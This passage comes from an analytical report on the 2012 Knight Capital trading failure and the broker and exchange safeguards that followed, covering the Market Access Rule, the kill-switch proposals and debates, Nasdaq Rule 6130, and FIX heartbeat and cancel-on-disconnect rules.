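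Some of the Chicago Fed interviews took place before July 2011, so they describe the conditions the rule was meant to change and are poor evidence of whether it worked. Some trading firms told Clark and Ranjan that industry guidance was enough because firms understood the risks better than regulators did, but the Chicago Fed's summary of the whole project reports that participants at every level wanted regulators to set best practices and monitor compliance.

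### Stopping a system and approving a change

The text of the rule does not mention a kill switch. A low enough credit threshold would automatically stop new orders, but the rule does not require a way to cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. It also does not specify who may stop a program, how quickly they must act, or who must agree before trading resumes.

The Market Access Rule also doesn't mention testing new code, or requiring a second approval to install it, change a limit or release a blocked order. The rule's general duty is broad enough to cover some of this, and the SEC relied on it after Knight's failure in 2012 to criticise how the firm installed software and responded to incidents. Broad wording lets one rule cover both small and large brokers, and it doesn't go out of date when technology changes, but a firm may learn what "reasonably designed" required only after it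 has lost money.

The broker's exclusive control provides a form of separation, because a customer who wants a larger limit has to persuade another firm, which would bear part of the loss if the customer could not pay. But when a broker trades through its own systems, the same firm writes the program, sets the limits and decides whether to raise them, and the rule does not require a second person to approve any of those decisions.

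## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker based in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, partly for itself and partly for customers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The Market Access Rule had applied to the firm for just over a year.

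The fullest public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wanted to establish which rules Knight had broken, so the order describes the missing controls in detail but includes little about what the technicians knew at the time.

### Code left over from 2003

Knight's router, SMARS, took parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where it could still run if an order had a certain flag set to "yes".

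While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disconnected Power Peg from the counter. Knight didn't retest Power Peg afterwards, and because nobody was using it, the fault had no effect for seven years.

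On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved the NYSE's Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag. Setting the flag to "yes" marked an order as being for the NYSE scheme on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

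Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for developing and installing code. Installing software in stages usually makes it possible to catch a fault on a few servers before it reaches the rest, but the flag probably had no use until the NYSE scheme opened on 1 August, so the missed server would have given little sign of trouble before then.

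### Why Power Peg never stopped

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the flag on the order is set to "yes". Any of the seven updated servers handles the order correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg sends a child order for 100 shares, and a seller fills it. Before 2005, the counter would have stopped the program after ten such purchases, when it reached 1,000.

Because the counter had been moved, purchases no longer reduced the amount Power Peg was trying to buy. After ten purchases the program still treated the parent order as unfilled, so it sent an eleventh child order, and then thousands more. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this to SMARS.

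The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 a second. Each parent order led to an average of almost 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares traded. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have blocked few or none of them.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of the problem came before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 open, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The failed installation caused these e-mails, but the orders that triggered them were separate from the 212 that caused the losses.

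Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Even someone who read one might have seen nothing wrong with a message that Power Peg was disabled, if they remembered that Knight had abandoned it in 2003. John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, critiqued the SEC's order paragraph by paragraph in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He asked whether Knight had received such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC's findings don't answer either question, but they show that nobody used the e-mails to diagnose the fault after trading began.

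When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in Knight's 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of position from different sources, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of any parent order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

Knight's monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them already. Heavy trading also slowed it down and made its reports inaccurate.

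Other traders could see from the prices that something was wrong. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the trading, and the price moved by over 10%.

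According to the law firm CMS (2012), SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that the single-stock circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash had halted trading in some of the shares and limited the damage. She may well be right, but each halt covered only one stock, so Knight's router could still trade the others.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

When a fault appears just after a software change, engineers often return to the previous version. Knight's technology team did this by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been handling the NYSE orders correctly. Without the new code they went back to Power Peg, and orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers could now produce unwanted orders.

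The old version had been harmless before 1 August only because orders weren't using the flag. To return to it safely, Knight also needed to stop sending flagged orders to SMARS. If SMARS divided orders equally among its eight servers, the share of flagged orders reaching Power Peg would have risen from one in eight to all of them when the team removed the new code. The SEC didn't say how SMARS divided the orders or when the team removed the code, so its findings don't show how much of the loss the removal caused.

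Kitchen Soap points out that going back to the last working version is an unsurprising thing to try, so it would be unfair to call the decision obviously careless. The team was right to suspect the installation, but the fault was on the server that the installation had missed. Staff could have avoided the mistake of leaving SMARS connected to the market while they experimented, even without understanding the fault.

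### What Knight was left holding

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, leaving a net short position that it would have to buy back. Together, these positions came to about $6.65 billion, compared with shareholders' equity of $1.4 billion the previous September.

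The two sides were nearly equal, so a rise or fall in the whole market would have done limited harm. The larger problem was probably that Knight had to reverse its trades after its own buying had pushed some prices up and its selling had pushed others down. The eventual loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion.

NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six of them, according to the trade magazine The Trade, so Knight had to close out the rest itself. The next day it announced that it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million, in a statement reproduced in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). In its results that October, the parent company, Knight Capital Group (2012), reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, a total of $461.1 million.

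### Would a second technician have found the missed server?

A technician missed a server during the installation, and nobody reviewed the work or noticed the mistake. The SEC said that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation "could have identified" the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. Whether a reviewer would have noticed it depends on how they checked the installation.

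Comparing the code on all eight servers would very probably have exposed the one that was different. A reviewer who read the new code for errors could have missed the problem, because the new code worked. A reviewer who sent a test order through an updated server, or signed a form after asking the first technician whether the job was done, could also have missed it.

In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw challenges the assumption that review makes software safe, citing Nancy Leveson, who led a review of the Space Shuttle's software in 1992. She told an SEC round table that NASA employed excellent engineers and was spending $100 million a year to maintain the code, yet reviewers still found gaps. Her example is a good reason not to expect a reviewer to find every flaw in a complicated program, but it is less persuasive about Knight's installation, where review only required checking whether eight servers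 held the same code.

Allspaw asks the more useful question of why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. If a dashboard or installation tool had wrongly shown success, a second technician looking at the same report would probably have believed it too. An automatic comparison of the servers might therefore be a better check than a second technician, whose approval could then depend on the result. Two-person authorisation adds most when the second person checks the servers directly instead of relying on the first person's account.

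The SEC found under the Market Access Rule's general duty that Knight's controls weren't sufficient to ensure the orderly installation of new code. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the missing review among Knight's violations. The SEC had not ordered every broker to use two technicians, but other brokers had good reason to read the case as a warning about their own installations.

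The SEC also said that including the 97 e-mails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disconnected counter. The second claim seems stronger, since any test that filled a whole parent order should have shown Power Peg continuing to send orders. Deleting the Power Peg code in 2003 would have been simpler still, because the flag would then have had no old program to start.

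### Comparing what entered the router with what left it

Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were legitimate, so they passed these checks. The fault arose afterwards, when SMARS turned the parent orders into child orders.

One control did carry over from parent to child orders. It stopped Knight from buying at more than 9.5% above the best selling price, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best buying price, at the time SMARS received an order. But it didn't apply to orders received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have been a weak safeguard, because it didn't limit how many shares Power Peg could buy within that price range.

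Of the missing safeguards, a comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS would have stopped the unwanted orders earliest once Power Peg was running. If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares, the check would have added the shares already traded to those in open child orders and blocked any new child order that would have taken the total above 1,000. It would have needed its own count of shares traded, or the count from the part of Knight's system that recorded the parent orders as complete.

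Such a check is harder to build than the example suggests. A router may cancel a child order at one exchange and send it to another, so a simple count of everything sent would block legitimate trading. A commenter on the Kitchen Soap post, signing as JC, listed further complications, including rejected cancellations, delays and dropped connections. JC argued that these made an independent check more necessary, and that criticising its absence was hardly hindsight because the SEC had required one in 2010. Allspaw replied that the rule left firms to decide which limits were "appropriate". He was right about the limits, but the rule clearly required firms to block erroneous orders before they reached the market, and Knight had no adequate check of any kind at that point.

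### A limit that could stop orders

The 33 Account had a gross position limit of $2 million. If the combined value of Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, it increased by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in roughly the first second. Passing the limit didn't stop the orders because Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could. Knight also had no overall capital limit that would stop orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count unfilled orders.

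One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profits and losses. The firm hadn't extended this protection to SMARS, which sent about 1% or more of all orders traded in US-listed shares.

A firm-wide limit would have needed to be far above $2 million to allow normal business. At the same steady pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a 7% loss on that position would have been $7 million. The real pace was probably uneven, but almost any limit Knight could afford to reach would have prevented most of the loss.

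A limit on Knight's total daily purchases and sales might have been triggered late or not at all, because it would have had to allow for the firm's normal trading volume. Knight's market-making business traded an average of $29.3 billion of US shares a day in the third quarter of 2011, according to Knight Capital Group. A limit on its net position in each stock could have been much lower, because a market maker tries to sell most of what it buys.

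An automatic limit also works when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Comparing parent and child orders would have caught this fault, and the installation check could have prevented it, but neither would have helped with a program that traded badly in response to a correct order.

### Deciding when to disconnect

Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

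In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw is sceptical of this criticism. He argues that nobody can write down in advance how to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and that good responses come from practice and improvisation. That is true of diagnosis, but staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Knight could have had a written rule requiring staff to disconnect SMARS if the 33 Account passed a set amount and nobody could explain why within a minute. They could then have taken as long as they needed to diagnose the fault.

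Closing the whole firm for a day would have cost Knight less in revenue than it lost in an average minute of the fault. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, puts the loss at $10 million a minute. Knight's revenue in the third quarter of 2011 was $397.4 million, or about $6 million per trading day. Closing might also have lost Knight some customers. Disconnecting SMARS alone would have cost less than closing the firm.

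Staff didn't have these figures during the incident. They had an unreliable screen and an account that mixed several kinds of position, and they may have had reason to hope that the next repair would work. Allspaw (2019) compared the criticism of Knight for continuing to trade with the reaction to NYSE's shutdown over a technical fault in July 2015, which critics called unnecessary. He and three colleagues had written an article praising NYSE for accepting a sure loss to avoid a possibly larger one, but The New York Times turned it down and published a piece mocking the exchange.

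As Allspaw says, people judging either decision afterwards know how it turned out. But his comparison strengthens the case for written guidance. A technician who disconnects a system because it has passed an agreed limit can point to that limit if anyone later calls the stop unnecessary. Without such a rule, the technician risks being blamed personally and may feel safer waiting another minute. The SEC didn't say who at Knight had authority to disconnect SMARS, or how the firm eventually stopped it.

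### The test-data loss and the reviews that missed the router

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million through a different mistake in October 2011. It used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its market-making desks was still using that data when trading began on Monday. The desk generated automatic quotes from it.

Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. These changes made sense for that system, but Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for responding to incidents "narrowly", with changes meant to stop the same problem recurring. If Knight had applied the idea of stopping after a trade more widely, it might have asked what would make SMARS stop after unexpected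 trades.

This criticism depends less on hindsight than the claim about the installation check does, because the $7.5 million loss had already happened. A broader review might not have found Power Peg, but it could still have led to a firm-wide limit, which would have been enough to contain the damage.

A supervisory control group at Knight reviewed the firm's controls under the Market Access Rule, a senior member of the relevant business unit signed off the reviews, and a compliance analyst was supposed to check the work twice a year. But the firm's initial assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither that assessment nor the later reviews covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed.

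The annual certificate had a similar weakness. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. He didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error. The SEC accepted that all nine believed Knight was complying, but their signatures had added very little checking.

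### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss left Knight short of capital, and its customers and trading partners began to lose confidence. Without immediate help, the resulting liquidity crisis would have threatened its ability to operate, according to a notice from Knight Capital Group (2012). On 6 August investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at $1.50 each. That was nearly three times the number of shares Knight had used to calculate its earnings per share a year earlier, so existing shareholders kept a much smaller part of the company. The investment bank Jefferies led the rescue, and The Trade reported that the high-frequency trading firm GETCO took part.

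GETCO then bid for the whole company. The two firms announced a merger in December 2012 and completed it on 1 July 2013, forming KCG Holdings (KCG Holdings, *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013). In April 2017, Virtu, another electronic trading firm that had wanted to buy Knight in 2012, agreed to buy KCG for $1.4 billion (Cleary Gottlieb, *$1.4 Billion Merger of KCG Holdings and Virtu Financial*, 2017).

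Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013, three and a half months after its merger with GETCO. The case was the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013) press release. The SEC censured Knight, ordered it not to break the rules again and imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of Knight's losses from the fault. The charges also covered short sales, because Knight had marked many of its orders incorrectly and sold shares without arranging to borrow them.

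Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers, linked capital limits to order entry and responded to incidents. If Knight objected to a recommendation and they couldn't agree on an alternative, Knight had to follow the consultant's decision. Knight couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's written approval, or give the consultant other work until two years after the engagement ended. The consultant had to certify that Knight had made the changes and that its controls were reasonably designed, then return within 180 days to check how the controls were working.

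## The exchange kill switch proposed after Knight

Eight weeks after Knight's failure, the US share exchanges proposed measuring each broker's position themselves and cutting off any broker that exceeded a limit. They set out the plan in a letter to the SEC on 28 September 2012, as part of an Industry Working Group (2012). NYSE, Nasdaq, BATS, Direct Edge and the Chicago Stock Exchange signed the letter, along with FINRA and the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), NSCC's parent company. The group also included 16 banks and trading firms, so firms subject to the switch helped design it.

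### Why the price-based halts missed most of it

The group wrote that Knight's case was unusual because order and trade volumes were abnormally high but prices "did not dislocate significantly". Single-stock circuit breakers respond to prices, so they did not stop the trading before it had done serious harm. The rules for cancelling erroneous trades also depend on how far the price has moved, so the exchanges had little scope to reverse Knight's trades.

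This fairly describes Knight's trading as a whole, although some stocks did move enough to trigger circuit breakers. Knight's unwanted positions averaged only about $43 million per stock. A program can build a position that size in a large company's shares over 45 minutes without moving the price by 10% in any five-minute period.

The group discussed tightening the price-based rules but found no obvious changes to make, apart from bringing forward the second phase of limit up-limit down. It opposed giving exchanges discretion over which trades to cancel, because firms would not know whether their trades would stand. It mainly proposed a control based on the size of a broker's position, regardless of price.

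### Calculating the exposure

The group called its measure "peak net notional exposure". Each exchange would track a broker's net notional exposure from the opening each day, counting net purchases and net sales alike. The letter gives an example with two stocks:

- A broker buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40 of them. It still holds 60 shares, a long position of $600.
- The broker sells short 100 shares of ABC at $5, meaning that it sells shares it does not own, and then buys 20. It is short 80 shares, worth $400.
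- Its net notional exposure is $600 + $400 = $1,000.

If the exchange subtracted the short position from the long one, it would get only $200. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. Subtracting those positions gives $350 million, which a large broker's limit might well allow, while adding them gives $6.65 billion.

The order of the trades also matters. If the broker made the four trades in the order listed, its exposure reached $1,100 after the short sale, and the last purchase reduced it to $1,000. A limit of $1,050 would have tripped after the short sale and blocked the purchase that reduced the broker's risk. A broker that buys one stock and sells another as a hedge has the same problem, because the formula counts both trades as exposure and the limit might trip between them.

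### Alerts, shutdown and restart

Under the proposal, each broker and exchange would jointly set limits for single connections or groups of them. The exchange's system would send automatic alerts as the broker's exposure passed set percentages of the limit. The broker would then look into the cause and could raise the limit "if appropriate". If exposure exceeded the limit, the exchange would shut down the broker's trading session. It would not reconnect the broker until an authorised person at the broker had given verbal confirmation and the exchange had accepted it.

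The design's most valuable feature is that trading stops if nobody acts, whereas at Knight it continued while staff looked for the cause. The restart rule is also a form of two-person authorisation, with the two people in different organisations. A faulty program cannot reconnect itself, because the exchange must speak to a person first.

The proposal's weak point is the process for raising the limit. A trader who believes the alerts are false can ask for a higher limit, and the group did not propose that a second person at the broker should approve the request. This requirement would have been a small burden on an ordinary day. During a fault, any delay in finding the second person would have helped the broker by keeping the old limit in force.

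The group wanted the triggers to be mandatory for every broker that belonged to an exchange. The triggers would count completed trades, so they could not stop an order before it traded. This would have mattered little in Knight's case, because a four-second delay at its average pace of about $2.5 million a second would have added only $10 million. The group said preliminary data showed the triggers would have helped in recent incidents, but it gave no figures. It left other measures, including gross exposure and trading volume, for further study.

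### Should a computer or a person decide?

The SEC held a public roundtable on 2 October 2012, four days after the letter. The morning session covered preventing errors, and the afternoon session covered detecting and stopping them (SEC, 2012). Everyone on the afternoon panel supported the idea of a kill switch, but they did not agree on how to build one, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

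The broker TD Ameritrade, which could already cut the connections in its own order routing system, was the most sceptical. In a letter the day before the roundtable, TD Ameritrade (2012) wrote that if a switch cut all of a firm's connections, the firm would have no chance of recovering within a reasonable time. The switch might stop the financial loss, but the damage to the firm's reputation would probably be far worse, so firms would hesitate to use it. TD Ameritrade doubted that such a limited tool could justify its cost and complexity.

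Lou Steinberg, the firm's chief technology officer, objected even more strongly to automatic switches. He said they were as likely to malfunction as any other software, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reported that he preferred exchanges to have a "human discussion" with a firm about unusual trading before stopping it.

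A broker with many customers has good reason to fear a false alarm, because the kill switch would lock them all out at once. But discussing the problem with the exchange first would take time. At its average pace, Knight would have added about $740 million to its positions during a five-minute telephone call, and its staff could not have told the exchange what was wrong.

Jamil Nazarali of Citadel, a large trading firm, suggested that each firm should have a manual switch with its own connection to the exchange. This would let a firm cancel its orders even if its trading system had stopped responding, but only after somebody decided to use it. Another panelist, the former high-frequency trader Dave Lauer, later argued in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* that computers should monitor these systems because they are too complex for people to monitor. An automatic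 limit can stop a position that nobody has noticed, but a person can step in when a program is obviously losing money and still within its limit.

### False alarms on busy days

Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against treating a kill switch as a "big red easy button". SIFMA reported that the panelists wanted several layers and thresholds, and time to explain themselves before the switch operated. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether switches that adjusted to conditions would add complexity, and whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better.

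The working group had already suggested adjusting the limits for market volume, which would reduce false alarms but weaken the protection. Suppose a broker's exposure normally peaks at $300 million and its limit is $500 million. If trading doubles on a busy day, the broker may reach $600 million without any fault. Doubling the limit to $1 billion would avoid the false alarm but let a real fault run twice as long.

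A faulty program's trades add to the volume, so they can loosen a limit that rises with it. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks, and a limit tied to the volume in those stocks would have loosened because of the fault. The volume of the whole market is a safer guide, because one broker has less influence on it.

The alerts were a reasonable answer to the request for time, since a broker could explain its trading before reaching the limit. A faster fault leaves less time to explain, but it also makes waiting for an explanation more dangerous.

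### Who should set the limit?

Steinberg also thought firms would be reluctant to cut themselves off from the market. This raised the concern that they would set limits too high to trip when needed, according to an exchange's filing published by the SEC (2013). The Chicago Fed researchers had already heard of this happening at one exchange.

When someone at the roundtable described stopping trading as a "commercial" decision for each firm, Schapiro disagreed. She said it also affected the integrity of the market and people's confidence in it. She had the better argument, because Knight's orders had moved prices for everyone else trading those stocks. A firm setting its own limit will think about its own losses but has less reason to consider the harm to others.

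Exchanges would not necessarily choose better limits than brokers would, because they earn fees from trading and know less about how much a broker can afford to lose. Setting the limit jointly, as the working group proposed, seems better than leaving it to either side, provided that the exchange will refuse a figure that is plainly too high.

### Does the switch distract from testing?

According to the SEC notice, much of the roundtable was about the kill switch. A firm that expects the exchange to stop its mistakes might take less care to prevent them, and money spent on a switch can't be spent on testing.

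The morning panel's discussion of testing makes this worry less convincing. The panelists said that nobody can know how much testing is enough, and that firms should judge it by what an error might cost. They favoured peer review throughout development and an internal quality-assurance team, and thought an outside reviewer would need a long time to learn the business. These practices may reduce errors, but the working group had also warned that testing would not detect every one.

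Nazarali told Markets Media that a software fault started Knight's failure, but that it lasted more than half an hour because a kill switch was either missing or didn't work. Lou Pastina, who ran operations at NYSE, asked for both common coding and testing standards and a kill switch at the exchanges, according to another Markets Media article. An exchange kill switch still leaves firms with good reason to test their software. A broker that lost 7% on a $500 million position, as Knight did on its much larger one, would lose $35 million.

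### From a mandatory trigger to an optional one

BATS and Direct Edge introduced kill switches in November 2012, but the exchanges took longer to agree on a common design. In September 2013 the SEC's new chair, Mary Jo White, called the heads of the exchanges to Washington and told them to offer kill switches, according to a Reuters report quoted in Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). The month before, a software fault had halted trading in all Nasdaq-listed stocks for three hours. That halt added to the pressure for kill switches, although a switch for cutting off brokers would not have prevented it.

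The exchanges' joint reply, FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure*, reported that they were still trying to agree on a common switch for shares after a year of work. That December, NYSE's sister exchange NYSE MKT filed its own plan and said NYSE would offer identical tools. Firms could divide their trading into groups, set limits for each, and block or cancel a group's orders in bulk. The exchange planned to introduce these tools in early 2014 and add automatic action in the following months.

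All of these tools were optional, which NYSE MKT presented as a balance between the views at the roundtable. But firms could still choose any limit or none, so this did little to address the concern about limits set too high. The alerts were more useful, since even a firm that refused an automatic block could learn that its position was growing unusually fast.

### How Nasdaq's Rule 6130 worked

Nasdaq's switch became available on 1 March 2014 under its Rule 6130. It was free and optional (SEC, 2014). A firm could set a limit for each of its market participant identifiers (MPIDs), the codes under which it enters orders. Nasdaq compared the total value of trades under each code with its limit and reset the total to zero each day.

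If a firm set a $100 million limit, Nasdaq would e-mail the firm as it passed $50 million, $75 million, $85 million, $90 million and $95 million. Once the firm exceeded $100 million, Nasdaq would disable the connections for that code and cancel its open orders. Nasdaq would then send the firm and Nasdaq's own operations staff a notice of how many orders it had cancelled and how many auction orders remained.

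If a program built up exposure at Knight's average pace entirely on Nasdaq, the first warning e-mail would go out after about 20 seconds and the shutdown would follow about 20 seconds later. Nobody is likely to diagnose a fault in that time, so the automatic shutdown matters much more than the warnings. The e-mails that Knight's staff overlooked are another reason not to rely on this kind of alert.

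Some orders could remain active after the shutdown. Nasdaq does not allow firms to cancel orders for its opening auction from 9:28 to 9:30 a.m., or for its closing auction from 3:50 to 4 p.m., and the same rule applied to the switch. The switch also left orders in place just before the auctions that follow a trading halt or begin trading in a newly listed company. Unfilled auction orders were cancelled only when the auction ended. A program that failed at 9:29 a.m. could therefore still buy shares at 9:30, after Nasdaq had cut it off.

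The protection also depended on how a firm assigned its codes. If several trading desks shared a code, a fault at one would stop them all. A firm that gave each of three desks its own code and a $100 million limit could build up $300 million on Nasdaq before all three limits stopped it. The switch did not protect a code that had no limit.

Firms could change their limits during the day, and the rule did not require a second person to approve the change. Restarting was harder because the firm had to contact Nasdaq's operations staff and explain why the switch had tripped and why it was safe to resume. This went further than the verbal confirmation in the 2012 letter, since the firm had to explain the cause. However, Nasdaq's description says only that staff will reactivate the connection "upon such request". It sets no standard for judging the explanation and doesn't require it to come from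 someone other than the trader who wants to resume.

Nasdaq described the switch as part of a standard level of protection that it had coordinated with the other exchanges. Nasdaq (2014) cited a risk-management gateway that the SEC had approved for NYSE in February 2009 to show that the idea was uncontroversial. NYSE therefore had permission to offer optional protection more than three years before Knight's failure, which also shows the limits of a voluntary approach.

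NYSE's limits are still optional under its current Rule 7.19, although its gross limit can now take effect before waiting orders trade.

### When ten exchanges each see a tenth

A broker can send orders to many exchanges, but each exchange's kill switch counts only the trading on that exchange. Even exchanges with the same owner proposed separate switches. PHLX, which belonged to Nasdaq's parent company, proposed its own optional switch under a different rule, according to the SEC notice.

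Knight's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The SEC did not publish Knight's exposure by minute or by exchange, so the estimate assumes that the $6.65 billion built up evenly over 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, that it was split equally among ten exchanges, and that Knight would have lost 7% of whatever position it held when the limits tripped.

| Limits | Time until they trip | Total position by then | Loss at 7% |
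|---|---|---|---|
| One $500 million limit on the whole position | 3.4 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |
| $500 million at each of ten exchanges | 33.8 minutes | $5 billion | $350 million |
| $50 million at each of ten exchanges | 3.4 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |

With a $500 million limit at each exchange, no switch would have triggered until three-quarters of the damage was done. The 7% probably overstates the loss on the smaller positions, which would have moved prices less, so the gap between the outcomes could be even wider.

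Real trading is spread unevenly across exchanges, which helps a little because the busiest exchange would reach its limit sooner. If one exchange had received 30% of the trading, its $500 million limit would have tripped after about 11 minutes, with the total position at almost $1.7 billion. But the other exchanges would still have been open, and a router blocked at one exchange may send more orders to the rest.

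Cutting each exchange's limit to $50 million would cause false alarms. Suppose a market maker buys $60 million of a stock on one exchange and sells the same number of shares at the same price on another. It has no position left, yet each exchange records an exposure of $60 million and shuts the firm down. Trading firms regularly buy in one place and sell in another, so low limits at each exchange would often stop firms that were taking little risk.

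The working group suggested that an exchange could send the others a confidential notice after halting a firm. This would help most in the uneven case, where the other exchanges could learn of the problem after 11 minutes. With equal shares, the first notice would come after almost 34 minutes, when the other limits were about to trip anyway. The group said the idea needed more work, partly because not every firm belonged to every exchange.

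For the longer term, the group suggested a consolidated control at DTCC's clearing houses, which receive trades from all the exchanges. In 2012 the trades often arrived too late, because some firms offset their purchases against their sales before reporting them and held back the reports until late in the day. NSCC had asked the SEC in 2006 to let it require reports in near real time, and in 2008 to let it guarantee trades sooner. The SEC was still reviewing both requests when the group wrote its letter. The roundtable panelists also called for every firm to report in real time. NSCC introduced its Limit Monitoring tool in 2014, but the tool could not block trades.

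The broker sends all the orders, so it can apply a single limit more easily than any exchange can. The Market Access Rule already required brokers to have such controls, and the exchanges meant their switch as a backstop in case those controls failed. However, separate limits at each exchange give weak protection against a fault spread across all of them.

Citadel (2014) welcomed Nasdaq's kill switch but argued that optional tools at each exchange were not enough. According to Citadel, NYSE had detected Knight's erroneous trading within a few minutes, but it continued for more than 30 minutes because NYSE had no switch to stop it. Citadel wanted the SEC to require every exchange to run its own switch, with clear authority and responsibility to block trading that appeared erroneous and likely to do serious harm. European rules later placed duties on exchanges too.

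This approach works better when a broker's exposure is divided, because exchange staff can recognise a flood of senseless orders without knowing the broker's total position. They might also mistake an unusual strategy for a fault. The working group had opposed discretion over cancelling trades for a similar reason, but cancelling a completed trade deprives the other firm of a trade it may already have relied on. A block stops only future orders, and the exchange can lift it after a telephone call, so letting staff decide when to impose one is easier to defend.

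## Heartbeat monitoring and automatic cancellation on disconnection

When a firm loses its connection to an exchange, its untraded orders stay open at prices it chose before the failure. The exposure limits proposed after Knight would do nothing about these orders, because they have not yet traded. How long they stay open depends on how quickly missed heartbeats reveal the failure and on which orders the exchange's cancel-on-disconnect function covers.

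### From silence to disconnection

Many trading firms, brokers and exchanges send each other orders in a common message format, FIX (Financial Information eXchange). Under FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020), the firm and the exchange agree on a heartbeat interval when the firm logs on. The exchange can require one value, allow a range, or accept whatever the firm proposes.

If a firm and an exchange agree on a 30-second heartbeat interval, each side runs a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives from the other. An order restarts it just as a heartbeat does, so each side needs to send heartbeats only when it has nothing else to send. If 30 seconds pass without a message from the firm, the exchange sends a test request containing an identifier. The firm's software must reply with a heartbeat carrying the same identifier, which shows that it received the request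 and isn't just sending heartbeats on a timer.

The specification suggests waiting 1.2 to 2 times the interval for this reply, or 36 to 60 seconds here. If no valid reply arrives, the exchange sends a logout message giving the reason and closes the connection, 66 to 90 seconds after the firm's last message. FIX doesn't define what should happen to the firm's waiting orders, so each exchange sets its own rule.

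### The rules at CME and Cboe

CME and Cboe, which runs US share and futures exchanges, both act after two heartbeat intervals without a message from a firm. CME Group's *Session Layer* recommends an interval of 5 to 60 seconds, so CME disconnects a silent firm after 10 to 120 seconds. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the exchange sends a warning after the first silent interval and accepts any message from the firm as a reply. This test is weaker than the one in the FIX specification because a firm can pass it with an ordinary heartbeat.

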